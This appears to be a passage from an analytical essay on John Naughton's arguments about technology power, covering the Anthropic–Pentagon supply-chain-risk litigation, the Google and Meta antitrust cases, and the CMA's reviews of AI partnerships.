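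The commercial motive has grown stronger since the paper appeared. The technology analyst Benedict Evans, quoted by Willison (2026), explained OpenAI's advertising project partly as a way to cover the cost of the 90% or more of users who do not pay. Chatbot advertising is not yet an auction of intentions. The novelist Robin Sloan, quoted in Unsung's *Battered, bedraggled, inexplicably enthusiastic about a bargain flight to Bermuda*, wrote in 2026 that an industry of influence around chatbots "hasn't yet arisen … though it is stirring".

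More competitors might not help, because firms that need advertisers could compete by offering them more influence over users. Chaudhary and Penn expect the intention economy to begin as competition between established technology companies. Penn proposes regulation, which would have to cover small companies as well as large ones. Concentration would still make the political danger worse. If a few assistants serve most voters, one company's decision to favour a candidate could sway an election, whereas the biases of many assistants might partly cancel out.

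### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Naughton usually worries that governments cannot control technology companies. In early 2026 he sided with a company that refused a government's demands.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025 to supply its AI model, Claude. The contract ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. According to the *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, Anthropic's position was that Claude could not yet be used safely for either purpose. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. After Anthropic refused the change, Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, and Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products.

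On 2 March Naughton recommended Jasmine Sun's long account of the dispute and wrote that the implications were severe "for democracy, human safety and security". He also quoted the technology writer Azeem Azhar, who pointed out that no Chinese AI company had received the same designation. Naughton called this "a very good reason for supporting Anthropic" and for paying for Claude, which he had done almost from the start. A subscription helps Anthropic survive the loss of government business but gives the subscriber no say over what Anthropic permits. Some of the money goes to Google and Amazon, whose computers Anthropic rents.

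The government had used two different laws against Anthropic, so two courts heard challenges, and they have since split. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California set aside one designation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) says of the government's evidence, "The record is slim." Lin found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

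On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) sets out the reasoning. The 2018 procurement law covers the risk that anyone might "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function, and the majority held that this requires no bad motive. Anthropic said it had no remote kill switch, but the judges answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot rely on an old one forever. They also held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI safety. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Because the law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", she read it as covering only subversive and deceptive acts, not "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions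 on a product's use.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), which quotes the petition. The former CIA director Leon Panetta supported the request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November, and the designation remained in force.

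The Pentagon's complaint resembles Naughton's complaint about Starlink. Officials feared that a private supplier might stop its software from working during a military operation, and they cited questions an Anthropic executive had asked about Claude's use in one such operation. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute argued that a company may decline the government's business, but that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses. Four days after praising Anthropic, Naughton recommended an essay that warned of suppliers with this kind of control.

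The two positions are compatible only with some distinctions that Naughton did not draw. Anthropic wrote its limits into the contract before the Pentagon signed it, while Ukraine discovered Musk's limits during a war. The Pentagon could also turn to other AI companies, although until shortly before the dispute Anthropic was the only leading lab whose services worked on classified networks. More competition would have made Anthropic's refusal less of a problem for the military. It is a weaker defence to say that Anthropic's restrictions were good, because that makes democracy depend on which executive runs the company.

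### Whether the state is the greater danger

The government can do much more to a company than the company does by refusing a contract, which denies the government one product. According to Lin's order, the government also banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* reports that in April the Washington judges had described the harm to Anthropic as "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". That description leaves out the effect on others. Henderson pointed out that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

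If that is the greater danger, breaking up large companies could make it worse. A government with many suppliers can punish one and rely on the others, and a government that wants to watch its citizens needs only one capable company willing to help. Competition takes away an owner's power to resist a government, whether the owner would use it to obstruct an elected government or to refuse an abusive one.

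Being indispensable doesn't protect a company much either. Freedman quotes Pentagon sources who said commanders had become so dependent on Claude that, if Anthropic tried to withdraw it, the administration would use government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready. SpaceX is similarly essential to the United States, and Freedman thinks the government could force it to comply in an emergency.

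Naughton could reply that concentrated companies make a state more dangerous, because the state can reach many people by pressuring a few firms. Bremmer (2025), in *The Technopolar Paradox*, calls the result a "frightening fusion of tech power and state power". The Trump administration has pressed other countries to adopt Starlink during trade negotiations, according to Verfassungsblog's *Starlink, the Cloud, and Corporate Dependency* (2025), and each country that agrees becomes dependent on both Musk and Washington. The American cloud companies likewise give a US president a way to pressure Britain that would not exist if British public services used many providers in different countries.

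This reply works better for foreign governments than for Americans. In the United States, the obvious protection against mass surveillance is a law that forbids it, whoever supplies the software. If Congress wrote Anthropic's two restrictions into law, citizens would not have to rely on a company's contract terms. This fits Naughton's view that democracies should set the rules for powerful companies, provided the rules also bind the government. But an administration that used procurement law to punish a company for its opinions could use antitrust law in the same way, so competition law, Naughton's preferred remedy, is safe only where courts are willing to stop that.

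## Antitrust and structural remedies

Naughton's fourth premise is that competition law can reduce the power of the big technology companies. The law has four main tools for this, which differ in when the authorities step in and how much they have to prove.

Merger control comes earliest, because a regulator can use it before a company has abused its position. In 2020 Facebook, now Meta, bought Giphy, a library of short animated images that people add to messages. The CMA concluded that the deal would reduce competition and ordered Meta to sell Giphy, which it did in 2023 for a fraction of what it had paid. The order was also a structural remedy, because it changed what Meta owned. Structural remedies can also be used without a merger, as when AT&T gave up its local telephone companies in 1984 to settle an American antitrust suit over its treatment of competitors.

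Microsoft's 2001 settlement with the US government was a conduct remedy. Microsoft kept Windows and its Internet Explorer browser but had to let PC makers promote rival programs. A judge had ordered a break-up the year before, but an appeals court had overturned the order.

The newest tool is a set of rules written in advance for dominant platforms. Under the EU's Digital Markets Act, the European Commission designates some large platforms as "gatekeepers". Gatekeepers must not, for example, rank their own services above a competitor's, even if the Commission has not proved that they broke competition law.

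### What Naughton has asked for

In his April 2024 column about AI start-ups, Naughton praised the CMA for its proactive stance and for forcing the sale of Giphy. Both concern stopping incumbents from buying up competitors. The Giphy sale was a break-up only in the mild sense that a regulator undid a recent purchase.

Naughton (2023), in *Has Google's monopoly on the search engine market finally timed out?*, discussed the US government's antitrust case against Google. He wrote that the government had been "asleep at the wheel" for almost a quarter of a century and had finally woken up to its democratic responsibilities. In his account, Google made its search engine the default on products it controlled, such as Android phones and the Chrome browser. Elsewhere it paid about $10 billion a year for privileges such as being the default on iPhones. Naughton reported without objection that the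 government wanted to break up the company, but he complained about the secrecy of the trial. Judge Amit Mehta had refused to allow a public audio feed, and the court had sealed large parts of the proceedings.

Naughton conflates two lawsuits in his column. The trial in Washington was about search, but the "serial acquisitions" and manipulated auctions he mentioned belonged to a separate suit in Virginia about advertising technology. He also wondered why Google paid so much to be the default if its search engine was as good as the company claimed. But Evans, in *Competing in search*, quotes testimony from Eddy Cue, the Apple executive in charge of the deal, that Apple would not have switched to Microsoft's Bing at any price because Bing was worse. Evans acknowledges that some of this may be posturing. If Cue meant it, ending the payments would cost Apple a lot of money without winning Bing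 many users.

Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly. Naughton's column that month was headlined "If Google's monopoly is broken, it will be good for consumers too". A ban on exclusive deals would break a monopoly without breaking up the company if enough users then switched to competitors. His column of 23 November 2025 discussed the failure of the FTC's suit against Meta, which could have forced the company to sell Instagram and WhatsApp.

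Naughton mainly wants regulators to act earlier and more firmly, especially against acquisitions. He has welcomed lawsuits that sought break-ups, but that support falls well short of a plan to break up Gamman.

### Doctorow's history of merger law

In a Memex 1.1 post five days after the Meta column, Naughton recommended *The long game*, an essay by the novelist and campaigner Cory Doctorow (2025), because it gave the historical context for the column. Doctorow argues that early American trustbusters tried to prevent monopolies as well as break them up, because they thought a monopoly would corrupt politics and be very hard to dislodge once it existed.

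That changed in the Reagan years, when lawyers and economists associated with the University of Chicago persuaded courts that most monopolies were efficient. Wealthy backers paid for judges to attend seminars on the new doctrine at luxury resorts. According to Doctorow, 40% of federal judges went, and they ruled more favourably towards monopolies afterwards. Their decisions became precedents that constrained the judges who had not attended.

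Doctorow says the doctrine allowed one exception, for a company that merges because it wants a monopoly. Regulators still let Mark Zuckerberg's purchases through, even though he had written that "it is better to buy than to compete". But the exception was weaker than Doctorow suggests. Frank Easterbrook, a Chicago scholar who became a judge, held that intent is a poor guide because every competitive firm wants to beat its rivals, and on that view Zuckerberg's emails would have proved little even in 2012.

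Doctorow finds encouragement in the breakup of Standard Oil, which campaigners eventually won more than two decades after Congress passed the Sherman Act in 1890. The case also shows how long it can take to break up a monopoly once it has formed.

### Five AI partnerships

The CMA came closest to the early enforcement that Naughton had praised. It opened reviews of five AI partnerships, according to the law firm Weil, but blocked none of them.

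| Partnership | Decision | Why the CMA took no action |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral AI | May 2024 | Microsoft had not gained enough influence |
| Microsoft and Inflection AI | September 2024 | The CMA could review the deal but saw no serious threat to competition |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Anthropic's UK sales and the firms' combined market share were below the legal thresholds |
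| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | Google had not gained enough influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Microsoft's influence had not grown into control |

Macfarlanes' *Open and shut* explains that British merger law recognises three levels of control, from lowest to highest: material influence over a company's policy, control in practice, and legal control. The CMA can step in only when an investor reaches one of these levels or moves to a higher one.

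Microsoft's influence over OpenAI shows how much this test can miss. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) records that Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, held an exclusive licence to most of its intellectual property and had for years been its only supplier of compute. Microsoft acknowledged that it had been able to influence OpenAI's policy since 2019. The CMA did not investigate in 2019 because AI was at a much earlier stage and OpenAI sold nothing in Britain. It did not investigate in early 2023 either, when Microsoft invested another $10 billion, because the level of influence seemed unchanged.

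OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and took him back four days later. The CMA suspected that Microsoft had helped to secure his return, which might mean that its influence over OpenAI had grown into control in practice. After fifteen months, the CMA decided that Microsoft had not gained control, partly because OpenAI had become less dependent on Microsoft's computers in the meantime. By then the deadline for reviewing the influence Microsoft gained in 2019 had long passed. OpenAI had been too small to worry about while the CMA could still have acted. The CMA added that its decision did not mean the partnership was free of competition concerns.

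Politics probably does not explain this record. Four of the five decisions came before the government removed the CMA's chair, Marcus Bokkerink, in January 2025 and replaced him on an interim basis with Doug Gurr, who used to run Amazon's British business. The fifth rested on the same legal test as the others. National Technology News' *UK competition regulator drops probe into Microsoft-OpenAI partnership* reported speculation that the regulator would go easier on big technology firms after the change, and it may have done so elsewhere.

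The change-of-control test itself looks like the bigger problem. The economist Cecilia Rikap argues that Amazon, Google and Microsoft surround themselves with start-ups, suppliers and research institutes that they dominate without owning, according to Critical Takes' *Newsletter No 26* (2026). If she is right, a regulator that waits for a change of control will keep missing this kind of dominance.

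### Google keeps Chrome and its advertising exchange

Mehta decided on remedies in the search case in September 2025. The government had asked for the sale of Chrome and possibly Android, and he refused both, as Hogan Lovells' *Federal judge says Meta is not a monopoly* notes. He barred Google's exclusive deals, so Google may still pay Apple and others to feature its search engine but may not stop them from also offering a competitor's. Google must also share some of its search data with qualifying competitors.

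Mehta extended the ban on exclusive deals to Google's Gemini assistant, so Google cannot use them to shut rivals out of the chatbot market in the way Naughton described for search. AI companies can also qualify for the shared data. But Mehta treated the rise of chatbots as a reason for a milder remedy, since new competitors might weaken Google without court intervention. Google and the government both appealed in early 2026.

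Google owns a leading ad server, the software websites use to offer advertising space, and a leading exchange, which auctions that space to advertisers. In the advertising case, Judge Leonie Brinkema found in 2025 that Google had illegally tied the two together by requiring publishers who wanted access to its exchange to use its ad server too. She did not find the tools that advertisers use unlawful.

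The Justice Department and 17 states wanted Google to sell its ad exchange and ad server. In September 2026, Judge Brinkema instead ordered Google to connect its ad server to competing exchanges on equal terms and share live auction data with them (Montoya, 2026, *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*). A monitor will supervise this for six years, though the plaintiffs had asked for fifteen. Brinkema thought a sale would be too complex and complained that nobody had found a buyer. Montoya points out that interested companies had testified but could not commit before examining the business. Like Judge Mehta, Brinkema counted AI as a reason not to order a sale, since AI might disrupt the market for display advertising.

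The final judgment was due within 30 days of the ruling, according to *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies* (Rijo, 2026). Google had said in 2025 that it would appeal against the finding that it broke the law.

European officials favored a different remedy for the same conduct. The Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025 and said that only the sale of part of its services would end its conflicts of interest. Constantin (2026) reports in *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* that this position was still preliminary a year later, so Google had not been required to sell anything in Europe either.

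Critics disagree about whom to blame. In an interview for *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup. What Comes Next?* (Hendrix, 2026), Barry Lynn of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, accused both judges of cowardice. Mihir Kshirsagar, a former enforcer now at Princeton, blamed the government's lawyers, who he said had concentrated on winning and had not hired enough engineers to challenge Google's claim that its systems were nearly impossible to separate. He found that claim odd from a company that advertises how well its AI rewrites code. Kshirsagar's explanation is more useful because it identifies a problem that regulators can fix by hiring engineers.

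Lynn also argued that the lawsuits had restrained Google, as the Lilliputians tied down Gulliver, by discouraging it from disruptive takeovers. That effect is hard to measure, because nobody can count the deals a company decided not to attempt. Google still agreed in March 2025, while both cases were under way, to buy the security firm Wiz for $32 billion, its largest acquisition ever.

### Why the FTC lost to Meta

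The FTC reviewed Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp at the time and declined to challenge them, according to WSGR's *Federal Court Doesn’t “Like” FTC Claim That Meta Is a Monopolist* (2025). By the time it sued in 2020, it had to show that Meta held a monopoly, which meant defining the market. It chose "personal social networking", or apps for keeping up with friends and family, where Meta's only competitors were Snapchat and a tiny service called MeWe.

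In November 2025, Judge James Boasberg rejected the FTC's argument that social networking was a separate market from other social media. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, he accepted that the distinction might once have made sense, but wrote "that wall has since broken down". Americans spent only 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time looking at friends' posts. Much of the rest went on short videos of the kind TikTok and YouTube also offer. He concluded that, with those two companies in the market, Meta did not have a monopoly.

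Boasberg held that, whether or not Meta had monopoly power in the past, the FTC must prove that it "continues to hold such power now" (quoted in Ortutay, 2025, *Meta prevails in historic FTC antitrust case*). *FTC Loses Challenge to Meta's Instagram and WhatsApp Deals* (Rosner and Jacobson, 2025) traces this requirement to Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency go to court over a violation that is happening or about to happen, but not over one that has ended.

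The legal scholar Tim Wu criticized the decision in DT Next's *The bad reasoning in the Meta antitrust ruling*. In a passage that the technology writer M.G. Siegler quotes and disputes, Wu argues that the relevant question was whether Meta had monopoly power when it bought its competitors. Boasberg's reading fits the present tense of the statute, but Wu is right about the incentive it creates. A company can buy a rival, profit for a decade and escape liability because another competitor eventually emerged. The FTC appealed in January 2026.

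Doctorow's account of indoctrinated judges doesn't explain this result very well, because the result depended on TikTok and the wording of one section. It better explains why the FTC allowed the deals in the first place. The FTC would not have needed to prove a monopoly then, because American merger law covers any deal that may substantially lessen competition.

That supports Naughton's case for acting early, but it is hard to tell early on which companies will become serious competitors. Instagram had 13 employees and no revenue in 2012. To block its sale to Facebook, the FTC would have had to predict that it would become one, and the CMA would have needed similar foresight about OpenAI in 2019. Regulators who act sooner need less proof of harm, but they will sometimes block harmless deals.

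### Rules for cloud computing

Rules set in advance avoid some of this, because they depend on a company's current position and require neither a merger nor a proven offence. By August 2026 the European Commission had moved to classify Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act, according to TechRadar's *Is Big Tech's grip on global influence already unbreakable?*. This matters more for AI than anything the courts have ordered, because a gatekeeper's duties could make it easier for an AI lab to switch compute suppliers or use several at once. But the Commission wrote the Act mainly for app stores, search engines and social networks, so it is unclear how well its duties will suit data centres.

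Britain has a similar system, in which the CMA can designate a company as having "strategic market status" in a particular activity and then write rules for it. It designated Google's search business in October 2025. In June 2026 it ordered Google to credit its sources better in AI search results and to let publishers opt out, according to an Indian Express headline on NewsNow's *Competition and Markets Authority news*. The order came faster than either American remedy, though it requires much less of Google than a sale would.

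### Markets move faster than courts

Bloomberg Law's *FTC’s Meta Loss Shows Enforcers in a Bind Against Tech* (2025) makes the most practical objection to antitrust, which is that enforcers wait for evidence of harm and then litigate for years, so even when they win, the market they set out to repair is about a decade older. *A Very Heraclitean and Schumpeterian Decision* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, welcomes the Meta ruling for recognizing that technology markets change constantly.

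Naughton's reply, implied by his praise for the CMA, is that regulators should act sooner. An essay in the Oman Observer draws the same lesson from the Meta case and calls for a preventive approach. Acting sooner doesn't help with monopolies that already exist. For those, the objection is strong where a new competitor has arrived, as TikTok did, and weaker for search, which Google has dominated for two decades.

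### Whether a break-up fits the offence

Douglas Melamed, a law professor who once led the Justice Department's antitrust division, has objected that a break-up may not fit the wrong the government proved. If the offence was an exclusive contract, the natural remedy is to ban the contract. Mehta reasoned this way about Chrome, which Google had not used to impose the illegal restrictions. Brinkema agreed with Google that courts do not order sales in tying cases.

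Montoya, rather than Naughton, offers a reply to this. The plaintiffs in the advertising case showed that whenever Google dropped a policy its customers resented, it replaced it with another that served the same purpose. A conduct remedy that forbids particular tactics leaves Google with a reason to invent new ones, which a sale would remove. Brinkema answered that courts do not impose structural remedies to ensure that a monopolist will have no incentive to break the law again.

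Melamed's objection has much less force against the cases Naughton cares about most. When the offence is buying a competitor, the obvious remedy is to sell it. The Giphy order required this, and the same remedy would have suited Instagram if the FTC had won. It is harder to apply to AI labs, because Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic but never bought the company. A regulator could make them sell those shares, but Anthropic would still need their computers.

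### Safety and China

Some people who worry about AI doubt that the industry needs more competition. In 2016 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a mathematical model of a race in which each team can go faster by skimping on safety. In their model, adding teams made a disaster more likely, especially when taking risks mattered more than skill.

A defender of Naughton could reply that the remedies he has supported would hardly change the number of AI labs in the race. Selling Chrome or Instagram creates another browser company or social network, not another AI lab. Keeping start-ups independent might add one, but several labs are already racing, and safety rules that apply to all of them would do more than tolerating a monopoly in the hope that it will be careful. This reply does not address a harder problem, which is that competition law could prevent the leading labs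 from slowing down together if they wanted to, because an agreement among competitors to hold back products may be an illegal cartel. Governments would probably have to write an exemption.

The other worry is that smaller American companies would lose to Chinese ones. The Noahpinion post *Would breaking up Google really do any good?*, by a blogger who generally favours tougher antitrust, asks readers to weigh technological progress and national security as well as consumers' interests. Siegler argues in *Judge Rules FTC Wasted Everyone's Time with Meta Case* that without Instagram, Meta could not have afforded to compete in AI.

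Events since then are a better answer to Siegler than any column. Meta kept Instagram and still fell behind labs that had no such business and raised money from investors instead. The worry is more serious for Google, whose advertising profits help pay for its chips, data centres and AI research. A forced sale of the advertising exchange would barely have affected that funding, since the exchange is a small part of Google's business. Splitting Google's AI laboratory from its search engine and data centres might well slow the laboratory, but neither the Justice Department nor the European Commission has asked for that.
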